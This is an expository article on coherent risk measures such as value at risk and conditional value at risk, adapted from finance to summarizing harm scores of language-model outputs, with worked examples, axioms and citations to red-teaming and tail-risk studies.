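# Coherent risk measures for summarizing harm in AI behavior

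## Harm scores and the distribution they form

A risk measure turns a distribution of uncertain losses into one number. Mathematicians developed the theory for finance, where the number can be the capital a bank must hold against a position. According to Hamel's *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018), the best-known family, coherent risk measures, was developed in response to an earlier industry standard that did not always reward diversification.

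The theory also applies to the behavior of AI models. A language model, a program that generates text in reply to a prompt, mostly gives harmless replies and occasionally gives harmful ones. Evaluators can score each reply for harm, but a developer choosing between two models usually wants one number per model. That number is usually the average, which can be low even when a few replies among thousands are very harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people query language models billions of times a day, so even very rare failures will happen.

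### From a prompt to a score

A harm score comes out of three steps, each with its own randomness. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes them formally. First, someone draws a prompt $x$ from a population, such as user requests or the items in a test set. The model then samples an output $y$ from its probability distribution over replies, $p(y \mid x)$, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. Finally, a judge, which may be a person or another model, gives the output a harm score $r(y)$. Throughout, a larger score means more harm.

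Chen and colleagues treat the last step as random too, because human raters disagree with each other and with themselves. One toxicity dataset they cite has labels from up to ten annotators per comment, and a comment's score can be the average of those labels.

Machines do most of the judging. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) surveyed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to draw out harmful outputs. Classifiers trained to detect harm served as judges in 51.3% of the papers, language models prompted to grade outputs in 46.1%, and human annotators in 17.1%. Many papers used more than one kind of judge. Commercial developers also use machine judges. Anthropic has assessed every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Petri, an open-source testing toolbox that uses a judge model to score the transcripts it produces.

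Harm scores use different scales. The judge that Angell and colleagues used returns one of five values between 0 and 1. The judge in *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a tool that generates tests for a chosen behavior, scores each conversation from 1 to 10. It can also be unclear what a score measures, since 30.3% of the surveyed papers did not define "harmful". Judges also make mistakes, which matter most among the worst outputs.

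### Variation across prompts and within one prompt

Two models can differ in which prompts they handle badly and in how often they fail on a given prompt. Tests that sample only one output per prompt cannot separate these two differences.

Angell and colleagues measured how much a model's answers to the same request vary. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse such requests. When each model answered once per request, always choosing its most probable next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

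Variation across prompts can be just as large, even when the prompts mean nearly the same thing. The same researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated Llama's probability of a harmful answer at about one in ten million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording.

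A standard identity, the law of total variance, splits the spread of the scores into these two parts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies it to language-model tests. Writing $X$ for the score of a random output to a random prompt $x$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = \operatorname{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big(\operatorname{Var}[X \mid x]\big).$$

The first term measures how much the average score differs from prompt to prompt. The second measures how much scores differ across repeated outputs to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. How the total divides depends on the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributed between 10.56% and 33.70% of the total to repeated sampling in creative idea generation, but there is no good reason to expect the same share for harm. In work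 closer to this subject, Gupta and colleagues ran each test scenario five times and found that scores barely changed for scenarios that nearly always or nearly never elicited the behavior. Scores for scenarios with middling averages were unstable and could come out high or low.

### The distribution function, the quantile function and the tail

Pool the scores over prompts and samples and they form a single distribution. Three invented models, each with 1,000 outputs scored from 0 to 100, will serve as the example from here on:

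- Model A has 100 outputs with a score of 10.
- Model B has 10 outputs with a score of 100.
- Model C has 20 outputs with a score of 50.

All their other outputs score 0.

The distribution function $F(t)$ gives the share of outputs whose score is at most $t$. For model A, $F(0) = 0.90$, because 900 of its 1,000 outputs score 0, and $F(10) = 1$. The quantile function runs the other way. It takes a share $p$ and returns the smallest score that at least that share of outputs does not exceed:

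$$F^{-1}(p) = \inf\{t : F(t) \ge p\}.$$

The 95% quantile of model A's harm scores is 10, because only 90% of its outputs score 0 and covering 95% of them requires including scores up to 10.

| Model | $F(0)$ | $F(10)$ | $F(50)$ | $F(100)$ | 90% quantile | 95% quantile | 99% quantile | 99.5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
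| C | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The tail is the set of worst outputs. At level 95%, it is the worst 5%, here the 50 outputs with the highest scores. Model A's tail is any 50 of its 100 outputs that score 10. Model B's tail contains its ten outputs that score 100 and forty that score 0. Model C's tail contains twenty outputs that score 50 and thirty that score 0.

Some of the literature uses scales on which higher scores are better. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) defines the same two functions for language models, but its scores measure quality, so the dangerous tail is at the low end. Hamel likewise works with financial gains. With harm scores, the signs flip and the dangerous tail is at the high end.

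### Risk measures and law invariance

Here, a risk measure is any rule $R$ that takes a distribution $F$ of harm scores and returns one number, $R(F)$. Hamel uses the term more narrowly, for rules that satisfy two axioms discussed in the next section.

Many evaluators already use a simple rule of this kind, the share of outputs at or above a threshold. Gupta and colleagues report the share of conversations that score 7 or more out of 10. Which of the three models looks worst depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 10, model A looks worst, with 10% of its outputs reaching it, compared with 2% for C and 1% for B. At 50, model C looks worst. At 75, only model B has any outputs that reach the threshold.

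All the measures treated here are law invariant, meaning that each gives the same value to any two sets of scores with the same distribution ("law" is an older word for a probability distribution). The order of the outputs, the prompts behind them and the people who read them can affect the value only through the scores. A rule that counted a harmful reply to a child twice would not be law invariant, because a law-invariant measure can treat that reply as worse only if the judge gives it a higher score.

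Law invariance leaves out information that can matter to a developer. Suppose model B's 1,000 outputs come from 100 prompts with ten outputs each. In one version, a single prompt draws a score of 100 all ten times. In another, ten different prompts each draw a score of 100 once in ten tries. The developer of the first version could perhaps fix the problem by blocking one kind of request, while the second version fails now and then on requests it usually handles well. The two versions have the same distribution of scores, so every law-invariant measure gives them the same value.

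The distribution also depends on what the evaluator pools. If the evaluator averages the ten scores for each prompt and studies the 100 averages, the version with scattered failures has ten prompts with an average of 10 and ninety with an average of 0, which is exactly model A's distribution. This removes the scores of 100 from the tail before any risk measure is applied. The overall mean is 1 with or without the averaging.

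### The mean as baseline

The mean is the simplest risk measure and the one that any other has to improve on. It gives every quantile the same weight:

$$\mathbb{E}[X] = \int_0^1 F^{-1}(p)\,dp.$$

For model A this is $0.10 \times 10 = 1$, for model B $0.01 \times 100 = 1$, and for model C $0.02 \times 50 = 1$. By this measure the three models are equally harmful.

There is still a good case for the mean, since anyone can compute and explain it and much of the field relies on it. When Anthropic compared its models with OpenAI's, it plotted each model's average score over all observed interactions. The attack success rate, which 86.8% of the surveyed red-teaming papers report, is also a mean, with each successful attack scored 1 and each failure scored 0.

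The mean is also fairly easy to estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that evaluators publish a standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, beside every score. If the 1,000 outputs are independent draws, the standard error of the mean is the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt{1000}$, which is about 0.09 for model A, 0.22 for model C and 0.31 for model B. Even the mean is therefore harder to estimate precisely when harm is rare and severe than when it is frequent and mild.

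Outputs that share a prompt are not independent draws, though, and here the two kinds of variation return. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives the variance of an estimated success rate when a test has $n$ prompts and $k$ outputs per prompt:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu - \mu^2 - \sigma^2}{nk} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the true rate and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the success probability across prompts. The algebra is the same if "success" means a harmful output. Taking more samples per prompt shrinks only the first term. Consider model B again, with $n = 100$, $k = 10$ and $\mu = 0.01$. If every prompt has the same 1% chance of a harmful output, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the standard error on the 100-point scale is 0.31, as before. If one prompt in a hundred always produces a harmful output and the rest never do, the first term vanishes and the standard error rises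 to about 1, as large as the mean. A fresh set of 100 prompts would contain no such prompt about 37% of the time, and the evaluator would then report a mean of 0.

The strongest argument for the mean is that it is proportional to expected total harm. If a model with a mean score of 1 produces a million outputs, the expected sum of their scores is a million, even if the outputs depend on one another. For someone who cares only about the expected sum, the three models are equally good, whatever the shape of their tails.

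The mean may also rank real models well. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used three judge models to score the responses of eleven language models to 901 socially sensitive prompts. Ranking the eleven by their average over the worst 5% of prompts, instead of by their overall mean, swaps only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their means were nearly equal, at 0.46 and 0.45, but their averages over the worst 5% were 3.50 and 3.78. This pair supports the paper's argument that averages obscure the worst behavior, but at least in this data, models with higher average harm nearly always had worse tails.

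Still, the claim about total harm holds only if one output with a score of 100 does as much harm as ten outputs with a score of 10, and judges seldom give any reason to believe that. Chen and colleagues note that a toxicity score of 0.85 might be very toxic in a workplace conversation and acceptable in historical research. Abhishek and colleagues treat their scores as an ordering and don't claim that they are calibrated to real-world harm. Their scale also uses a logarithm, which stretches the top, so a combined harm of 0.5 becomes about 0.7 and a combined harm of 0.99 becomes about 4.6. A similar change, such as squaring every score, would break the tie between the three models, giving means of 10 for A, 50 for C and 100 for B.

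An evaluator who averages harm scores has already judged how bad the worst outputs are by choosing the scale. The other measures leave the scores unchanged and make this judgment explicitly, through the weights they put on different parts of the distribution. Model A's harm is spread thinly over a hundred outputs and model B's is concentrated in ten, so whether B is worse depends on how much the worst outputs should count.

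## The axioms that make a risk measure coherent

A rule can give extra weight to the worst outputs in many ways, some of which produce absurd rankings. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a sensible measure should have, and called a measure coherent if it has all four. They were writing about financial losses, and checked the methods then in use, including the rules of American securities regulators, against these properties.

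The axioms involve comparing and adding harm scores, so each score must be defined on individual outcomes, not just by its distribution. An outcome specifies everything decided by chance: the prompt, the model's reply and the judge's ruling. A harm score $X$ assigns a number to each outcome, and $R(X)$ is the risk of $X$.

### Monotonicity

If $X \le Y$ in every outcome, then $R(X) \le R(Y)$.

Suppose two models answer the same prompts, and the judge never gives the first model's answer a higher harm score than the second's. A monotone risk measure cannot assign the first model a higher risk.

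A risk measure can easily break the monotonicity axiom. For example, an evaluator who dislikes erratic models might add two standard deviations to the mean harm score. A model that scores 0 or 100 with equal chance has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50, so its risk is 150. A model that always scores 100 has a standard deviation of 0, so its risk is 100. This measure rates the second model as safer, even though it always does the greatest possible harm.

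The trouble is that the standard deviation grows when scores spread in either direction, so the erratic model's harmless replies raise its risk. Nguyen, Shafiee and colleagues (2021), in *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement*, make the same complaint about investment, where the standard deviation cannot separate unwelcome surprises from welcome ones. One repair is to count only deviations above the mean. This upper semideviation is

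$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-\mathbb{E}[X],\,0)^2\big]}.$$

The semideviation is about 35 for the erratic model, which brings its risk to 85, below 100. The repair works only if the weight on the semideviation is at most 1. With a weight of 2, the risk would be 121, again above 100.

The erratic model is harder to catch than one that always fails, which is one argument for scoring it worse. A model that fails half the time, or one time in a thousand, might pass a short test and reach the public. But this is a testing problem, and an evaluator can deal with it by testing more, without counting harmless replies as harmful.

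### Translation invariance and positive homogeneity

For every constant $c$ and every $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$R(X + c) = R(X) + c, \qquad R(\lambda X) = \lambda R(X).$$

The equation on the left is translation invariance. If a harsh judge adds 5 points to every output, every model's risk rises by 5 and the ranking stays the same. The share of outputs above a threshold lacks this property. At a threshold of 75, model B looked worst of the three example models. If a judge were 25 points harsher on every output, model C's twenty scores of 50 would become 75, and C would look worst.

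Positive homogeneity, the equation on the right, requires that multiplying every score by a positive constant multiply the risk by the same constant. An evaluator who switches from a 100-point scale to a scale from 0 to 1 should therefore get the same ranking. The mean plus the variance violates this axiom. On the 100-point scale, model B has a mean of 1 and a variance of 99, for a total of 100, while a model that always scores 50 gets 50. On the scale from 0 to 1, model B gets about 0.02 and the steady model gets 0.5, so the ranking reverses.

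Homogeneity makes the risk of a model that always scores 0 equal to 0, and translation invariance then makes the risk of a model that always scores 40 equal to 40. So a risk of 40 means "as bad as scoring 40 every time". Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes*, describe an apparent consensus that any risk measure should satisfy at least monotonicity and translation invariance, the two axioms in Hamel's narrower definition.

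The objection to both equations is that they treat points as amounts of harm, as the mean does. Monotonicity needs only an ordering, so an evaluator whose scores are just ranks has good reason to insist on it and much less reason to insist on the other axioms.

### Subadditivity and what it means to add two harms

$$R(X + Y) \le R(X) + R(Y).$$

Adding harms makes sense when they affect the same person or the same task. Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan a course of medication, and one model call looks up the dose while another writes the schedule. If $X$ is the harm from a wrong dose and $Y$ the harm from a wrong schedule, $X + Y$ is the user's total harm from the task, which can reach 200.

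Pooling 1,000 outputs from each of two calls gives 2,000 scores, none above 100. Adding the two calls' scores for each task instead gives 1,000 totals, and their distribution depends on whether the calls fail together. Suppose each call behaves like model B. If the failures always coincide, ten of the 1,000 tasks have a total of 200, and if they never coincide, twenty have a total of 100. The mean total is 2 either way, but the worst-case total is 200 in the first case and 100 in the second. The sum of the two calls' separate worst-case scores is 200, which is an upper limit on the worst-case total in both cases.

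Subadditivity is useful in practice because teams can test parts of a task separately and still put an upper limit on the risk of the whole. If one team tests the lookup and reports a risk of 20, and another tests the schedule and reports 30, the whole task has a risk of at most 50, whether or not the failures happen together. Without subadditivity, a developer could also make a task look safer by splitting it into more calls and adding up their risks. Value at risk allows this, because failures can be too rare to change the 95% quantile of any single call but frequent enough together to change the quantile of the total.

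In finance, subadditivity is appealing largely because diversification lets a gain on one investment offset a loss on another. Harm scores have no gains, so a harmless schedule does not offset a wrong dose. Subadditivity still has a weaker justification here, because the two calls may go wrong at different times, and the worst totals can then be milder than the two separate tails added together.

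### The largest mean over alternative probabilities

Every coherent measure has the same form:

$$R(X) = \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q[X].$$

Here $Q$ is an alternative set of probabilities for the same outcomes, and $\mathcal{Q}$ is the collection of alternatives the evaluator takes seriously. The risk is the mean score under the worst of them.

Suppose half of the 1,000 test prompts are medical questions and half are programming questions, and the evaluator doesn't know which mix users will send. A cautious evaluator could use the larger of the two group means as the risk. If all twenty of model C's harmful outputs are answers to medical questions, the means are 2 and 0, so the risk is 2. If the harmful outputs are split evenly between the groups, both means are 1, so the risk is 1. This measure is coherent, but it is not law invariant, because the risk differs between the two cases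 even though the distribution of scores is the same.

A larger $\mathcal{Q}$ makes the risk measure more cautious. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the original probabilities, the risk is the mean. If it contains all possible probabilities, the worst of them puts all the probability on the most harmful output, and the risk is the worst-case score. Conditional value at risk at level 95% lies in between and lets each output become up to twenty times as probable. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) connects this form to distributional robustness, which means planning for the possibility that one's probabilities are wrong.

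Any measure of this form is coherent, because each mean $\mathbb{E}_Q$ satisfies all four axioms and taking the largest preserves them. For subadditivity, whichever $Q$ is worst for $X + Y$ gives $X$ a mean of at most $R(X)$ and $Y$ a mean of at most $R(Y)$, so $R(X + Y) \le R(X) + R(Y)$.

It is harder to show that every coherent measure must have this form. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, prove a more general result with a geometric argument, which can be applied to coherent measures. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, so that a list of their scores is a point in a space with one coordinate per outcome. Scores can be negative because an evaluator can subtract an allowance from each. A point is acceptable if its risk is at most 0. By subadditivity and homogeneity, sums and positive multiples of acceptable points are also acceptable,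 so the acceptable points form a cone with its tip at zero.

Take any $X$ and any number $m$ below $R(X)$. By translation invariance, $X - m$ has a risk above 0, so it lies outside the cone, and a plane can separate it from the cone. This plane gives each outcome a weight, such that the weighted total is at most 0 for every acceptable point and above 0 for $X - m$. No weight can be negative, because by monotonicity an acceptable point stays acceptable however far one of its scores falls, and lowering a score with a negative weight would eventually raise the total above 0. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are a set of probabilities $Q$, and $\mathbb{E}_Q[X] > m$.

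The same $Q$ also satisfies $\mathbb{E}_Q[Y] \le R(Y)$ for every $Y$, because $Y - R(Y)$ is acceptable. Since $m$ can be arbitrarily close to $R(X)$, the largest mean of $X$ over all such $Q$ is $R(X)$.

The theorem shows why a coherent measure can never return 150 on a 100-point scale, since no weighted average exceeds the largest score. It also implies that people who accept the axioms can disagree only about which alternative probabilities belong in $\mathcal{Q}$.

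### Comonotonic additivity

Two harm scores are comonotonic if they rise and fall together, so that no outcome is worse than another on one score and better on the other. For all outcomes $\omega$ and $\omega'$,

$$\big(X(\omega) - X(\omega')\big)\big(Y(\omega) - Y(\omega')\big) \ge 0.$$

A measure is comonotonic additive if $R(X + Y) = R(X) + R(Y)$ for every such pair. The harms in the medication example could form such a pair if the schedule repeats whatever error the lookup made. Subadditivity allows the risk of the total to be lower than the sum of the separate risks, but comonotonic additivity rules this out when the harms never offset each other.

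Coherence alone does not guarantee this, as the larger of the two group means shows. Suppose there are two medical outputs and two programming outputs. Let $X$ be 100 for one medical output and 0 for the rest. Let $Y$ be 100 for that same medical output and for both programming outputs, and 0 for the other medical output. The two scores are comonotonic. The risk of $X$ is 50, because the medical group is worse, and the risk of $Y$ is 100, because the programming group is worse. But $X + Y$ averages 100 in both groups, so its risk is 100 rather than 150. The risk of the total is lower than the sum of the risks only because a different group is worse for each harm.

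According to Majumdar and Pavone, the risk measures that satisfy the four axioms as well as comonotonic additivity and law invariance are exactly the mixtures of conditional value at risk at different levels. The case against comonotonic additivity is that harms that always occur together are the most likely to make each other worse, and the axiom does not allow for this.

### When harms compound

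Homogeneity and subadditivity both imply that doubling a harm at most doubles its risk. Föllmer and Schied object that a financial risk can grow faster than the size of the position. For example, an investor who owns a great many shares may struggle to find buyers for them all. Harm to people can also grow disproportionately. Someone may recover from losing a tenth of their savings to bad advice but be ruined by losing all of them.

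Their reply is to replace both axioms with a weaker one, convexity. For every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$R(\lambda X + (1-\lambda)Y) \le \lambda R(X) + (1-\lambda)R(Y).$$

A measure that is monotone, translation invariant and convex is a convex risk measure. The representation theorem survives with one change:

$$R(X) = \max_Q \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[X] - \alpha(Q)\big).$$

A convex measure subtracts the penalty $\alpha(Q)$ from the expected harm under the alternative probabilities $Q$. A coherent measure is the special case in which the penalty is always either 0 or infinite, so each alternative is either counted in full or excluded. The best-known convex measure that is not coherent is the entropic measure, whose penalty grows as $Q$ moves further from the original probabilities.

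A simple case shows how a penalty produces compounding. Charge nothing for the original probabilities and 150 points for any others. The measure is then

$$R(X) = \max\big(\mathbb{E}[X],\ \text{worst-case score} - 150\big).$$

For one call to model B, the mean is 1 and the other term is −50, so the risk is 1. For two calls that always fail together, the mean is 2 but the worst total is 200, so the risk is 50. Doubling the harm therefore multiplies the risk by fifty. For model A, two calls that always fail together have a worst total of only 20, so the risk just doubles, from 1 to 2. The pessimistic probabilities affect the risk only when the harms are large enough for them to raise the expected harm by more than their charge.

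The price is that separate certificates no longer add up. Two teams that each report a risk of 1 could be working on a task with a risk of 50. Convexity does leave them a substitute, which is to evaluate each call with its scores doubled:

$$R(X + Y) \le \tfrac{1}{2}R(2X) + \tfrac{1}{2}R(2Y).$$

In the example this gives 50, the correct value. The evaluator also has to state the penalty in the units of the scale, since a penalty of 150 points on a 100-point scale becomes 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

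Convex measures still miss one kind of compounding. Suppose one reply reveals a person's address and another reveals when they will be away from home. Each is a mild harm, but together they tell a burglar where and when to break in. A convex measure responds to the size of the total, and two mild scores still add up to a small total. A judge who reads the whole task could give it a high score, and the evaluator could then apply a coherent measure to the whole-task scores, which avoids adding the scores of separate replies. I think this is usually the better remedy for AI outputs, but whole tasks take more work to run and judge than single replies.

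### From finance to robots

Majumdar and Pavone argued for extending the axioms from finance to robotics. Roboticists mostly used the expected cost or the worst case, and Majumdar and Pavone found both inadequate. They doubted that passengers would be reassured that a self-driving car does not crash on average, and noted that a car whose goal was never to crash would never leave the garage. Designers can instead reshape the cost function to give large losses more weight, but Majumdar and Pavone warn that this easily turns into trial and error and can make a robot behave irrationally.

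Majumdar and Pavone explain the axioms by imagining a Robot Certification Agency that makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot may cause. The size of the deposit is the measure of risk. If a fixed fee of \$100 is added to the uncertain costs, the deposit should rise by \$100, which is translation invariance. If the agency counts in cents instead of dollars, the number should be a hundred times larger, which is homogeneity. Two robots working together should need no larger a deposit than they would need separately, because one may make up for the other's failure. If they always fail at the same time, there should be no discount.

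Majumdar and Pavone's argument for the axioms in robotics assumes that costs are in money. Money has natural units and can be added, so three of the four axioms follow almost immediately. Harm scores from a judge have neither property, so the argument carries over well if an evaluator can tie the scores to something countable, such as the cost of compensating a victim, and only loosely otherwise.

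They had their own doubts about subadditivity and comonotonic additivity. A humanoid robot may have one cost for leaning its torso and another for looking away from a target. Because its torso and gaze can't be operated separately, it is unclear what the sum of their separate risks would mean. Similarly, a judge may score a language model's reply for both toxicity and false claims, but a developer can't deploy one without the other.

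They also raised a difficulty with decisions that unfold over several steps, which matters for AI agents, models that take many actions in a row. Suppose an agent's first step leads with equal chance to one of two situations. In one, the final harm is 20, 0 or 0, each equally likely. In the other, it is always 10. The evaluator measures risk as the average of the worst two thirds of outcomes and accepts a risk of up to 10. Both situations have a risk of 10, so she would accept either one after the first step. Before the first step, however, there are six equally likely outcomes. The worst four are 20, 10, 10 and 10, which average 12.5, so she would reject a plan that she is certain to accept one step later.

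To fix this, Majumdar and Pavone work backward, replacing each situation with its risk and then applying the measure to those risks. In the example, this gives 10 at the start as well. They concede that a risk built up from nested steps is harder to interpret than the risk of the total harm.

### Which measure satisfies which axiom

The table extends the one in Majumdar and Pavone's paper. Their table lists law invariance as the only axiom that the mean plus the variance satisfies, but this measure is also translation invariant, because adding a constant to every score raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged.

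Two of the rows, spectral measures and distortion measures, are families. Spectral measures are weighted averages of the quantiles, with weights that never decrease toward the worst outputs. Bäuerle and Glauner confirm that spectral measures have every property listed. Distortion measures inflate the probabilities of bad outcomes before averaging. This wider family includes value at risk as well as many coherent measures, according to Bettels and Weber (2025) in *An Integrated Approach to Importance Sampling and Machine Learning*. A distortion measure is subadditive exactly when its distortion function is concave, meaning that each additional bit of probability counts for no more than the one before.

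A measure is coherent if it has a "yes" in each of the first four columns. All the measures except the larger of two group means are law invariant.

| Measure | Monotonicity | Translation invariance | Positive homogeneity | Subadditivity | Comonotonic additivity | Convexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
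| Mean plus variance | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Mean plus upper semideviation (weight at most 1) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Share of outputs at or above a threshold | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Value at risk | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Conditional value at risk | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Spectral measures | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Distortion measures | yes | yes | yes | if concave | yes | if concave |
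| Worst-case score | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Larger of two group means | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Entropic measure | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |

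## Value at risk, the score that few outputs exceed

Value at risk (VaR) at level $p$ is the $p$-quantile of the harm scores:

$$\operatorname{VaR}_p(X) = F^{-1}(p).$$

Value at risk at level 95% is the lowest score that no more than 5% of outputs exceed. Banks have relied on it since a 1996 amendment to the Basel accord, the international agreement on bank capital, made it part of the rules for market risk. According to *Fat Tails, VaR and Subadditivity* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2012), banks and their regulators preferred it to coherent alternatives mainly because it needs less data and its forecasts are easier to check against what later happens.

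The quantiles of the three example models are therefore their VaRs. At 95%, the VaR is 10 for A and 0 for B and C. At 99%, it is 10 for A, 0 for B and 50 for C. With 1,000 outputs sorted from least to most harmful, the 95% VaR is the score in position 950 and the 99% VaR is the score in position 990. Model B's ten harmful outputs begin at position 991, so they affect neither value. At 99.5%, model B has a VaR of 100 and looks worst, so each model has the highest VaR at one of these three levels.

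VaR carries the same information as the share of outputs above a threshold, but it fixes the share and gives the score. The VaR at 99% is at most 50 exactly when at most 1% of outputs score above 50. When outputs score only 0 (safe) or 1 (harmful), VaR keeps very little of this information. At 95%, it is 0 whether a model fails 0.1% or 4.9% of the time.

A developer can state a 95% VaR before release and check it against the scores of later outputs. Each output that scores above the forecast adds a penalty of 0.95 per point of excess, and each output that scores below it adds 0.05 per point of shortfall. The true 95% quantile has the lowest average penalty. For model A, the average penalty is 0.45 for a forecast of 10 and 0.95 for a forecast of 0. Statisticians call a measure elicitable if its true value minimizes the average penalty under some such rule. *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability*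 (Wang and Ziegel, 2014) shows that quantiles and the mean are the only elicitable distortion measures.

### When many outputs share a score

Most outputs score 0 for harm, and judges use only a few other values, so harm scores seldom follow the smooth distribution that textbooks often assume. In a smooth distribution, exactly 5% of outcomes lie above the 95% quantile. For model A, a tenth of outputs score 10, which is its VaR, and none score higher.

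VaR at 99% is harder to define for model B, because exactly 99% of its outputs score 0 and any number between 0 and 100 separates the best 99% from the worst 1%. The quantile function gives the lower end of this range, 0, which is the smallest score with $F(t) \ge p$. The other natural choice is the upper quantile, $\inf\{t : F(t) > p\}$, which is 100. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, remark that this ambiguity makes it hard to call any definition of VaR the obvious one. They use the lower end for losses, as do Wang and Ziegel, who treat the upper quantile as a separate measure.

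Testing more does not resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the true rate of harmful outputs is exactly 1% and an evaluator draws 1,000 fresh outputs. The sample's VaR at 99% is 0 if ten or fewer are harmful and 100 if eleven or more are. It is 100 about 42% of the time, and that chance approaches one half as the sample grows. Acerbi and Tasche show that the sample quantile keeps moving between the two ends of the gap as data accumulates, whereas the average of the worst outputs converges. A true rate of exactly 1% is unlikely, but a rate near it causes much the same problem in a test of ordinary size. At a true rate of 0.9%, the VaR of a 1,000-output sample would still be 100 about 29% of the time.

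VaR depends as much on the level as on the sample. Model B's VaR is 0 at 99% and 100 at 99.1%, so a regulator who raised the level by a tenth of a percentage point could make the safest-looking of the three models look the most dangerous.

### Nothing beyond the quantile counts

Every output in model B's worst 1% has the highest possible score, but the model's VaR at 99% would be the same if those outputs all scored 1. Acerbi and Tasche criticize VaR in general for not measuring how severe a loss is once it occurs.

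*An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (2021), which covers a wider family of measures than VaR, calls this property locality. A measure is local if its value stays the same when the distribution changes only above or only below that value. VaR therefore misses changes below its value as well as above it. If the scores of model A's 900 harmless outputs all rose from 0 to 5, the model's VaR at 95% would still be 10, although its mean would rise from 1 to 5.5.

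A developer can exploit this to meet a VaR target. Suppose the developer of model A must lower its VaR at 95% from 10 to 0. The developer could make fifty of the hundred harmful outputs harmless and let the other fifty become arbitrarily harmful. If those fifty each rise to a harm of 100, the model meets the target with a mean harm of 5, five times what it was before. This can also happen unintentionally, because training to lower VaR penalizes severe failures beyond the quantile no more than mild ones.

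Chen and colleagues controlled the VaR of toxicity in Meta's language model Llama 2 7B. They sampled 40 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and discarded those that a machine judge scored above a cutoff. They then scored each prompt by its most toxic remaining answer, using a second toxicity classifier in place of human raters, and chose the loosest cutoff that would, with high confidence, keep the VaR of these scores below a target. On prompts held back for testing, the VaR came out extremely close to the target. But they controlled VaR only at the 50%, 75% and 90% levels, so even the strictest setting placed no limit on toxicity in the worst tenth of prompts. Chen and colleagues say that quantile measures often underestimate tail risk, and they consider conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outputs, better suited to the purpose.

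### Two calls that pass and a task that fails

Of the four axioms of coherence, VaR fails only subadditivity, and a small example is enough to show how.

Suppose a task takes two model calls, and each independently causes a harm of 100 with probability 4%. Each call is harmless 96% of the time, so its VaR at the 95% level is 0. Both calls are harmless with probability $0.96^2 = 0.9216$, so the task causes some harm in the other 7.84% of cases. That is more than the 5% that VaR leaves out, so the VaR of the total harm is 100, even though the two separate VaRs sum to 0.

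CVaR at 95% handles the same task without trouble. For one call, the worst 5% of cases consists of 4% with a harm of 100 and 1% with none, and the average is 80. For the total, both calls fail in 0.16% of cases, giving 200, and the remaining 4.84% of the tail has a harm of 100. The average is

$$\frac{0.0016 \times 200 + 0.0484 \times 100}{0.05} = 103.2,$$

which is well below $80 + 80 = 160$.

If the two calls always failed together, the task would do harm only 4% of the time, and the VaR of the total would be 0. The task thus looks safer by VaR when the failures coincide, even though every failure then does a harm of 200. CVaR would instead rise from 103.2 to 160. A developer who used VaR to choose between two designs would have an incentive to make an error in one call trigger an error in the other.

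Long tasks make the problem worse. If an agent works in 100 independent steps, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a harm of 100, every step has a VaR of 0, even at the 99.9% level. But some harm occurs in about 9.5% of tasks, and the total harm has a 99% VaR of 100.

### The defense from fat tails

Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005) concluded in *Subadditivity Re–Examined* that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications, and that coherence alone therefore gives no reason to adopt a more complicated measure. Their 2012 paper is more cautious, but a theorem in it explains why VaR is subadditive for many financial losses.

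The theorem concerns fat tails, in which the probability of exceeding a score falls off like a power of that score. The simplest example is $P(X > x) = x^{-\alpha}$ for $x \ge 1$, where the tail index $\alpha$ is smaller when extreme losses are more common. If VaR leaves out a share $q$ of outcomes, then the VaR of one such loss is $q^{-1/\alpha}$. Now add a second, independent loss of the same kind. When the total is very large, usually one of the two losses is responsible, and either could be, so

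$$P(X + Y > s) \approx 2s^{-\alpha}.$$

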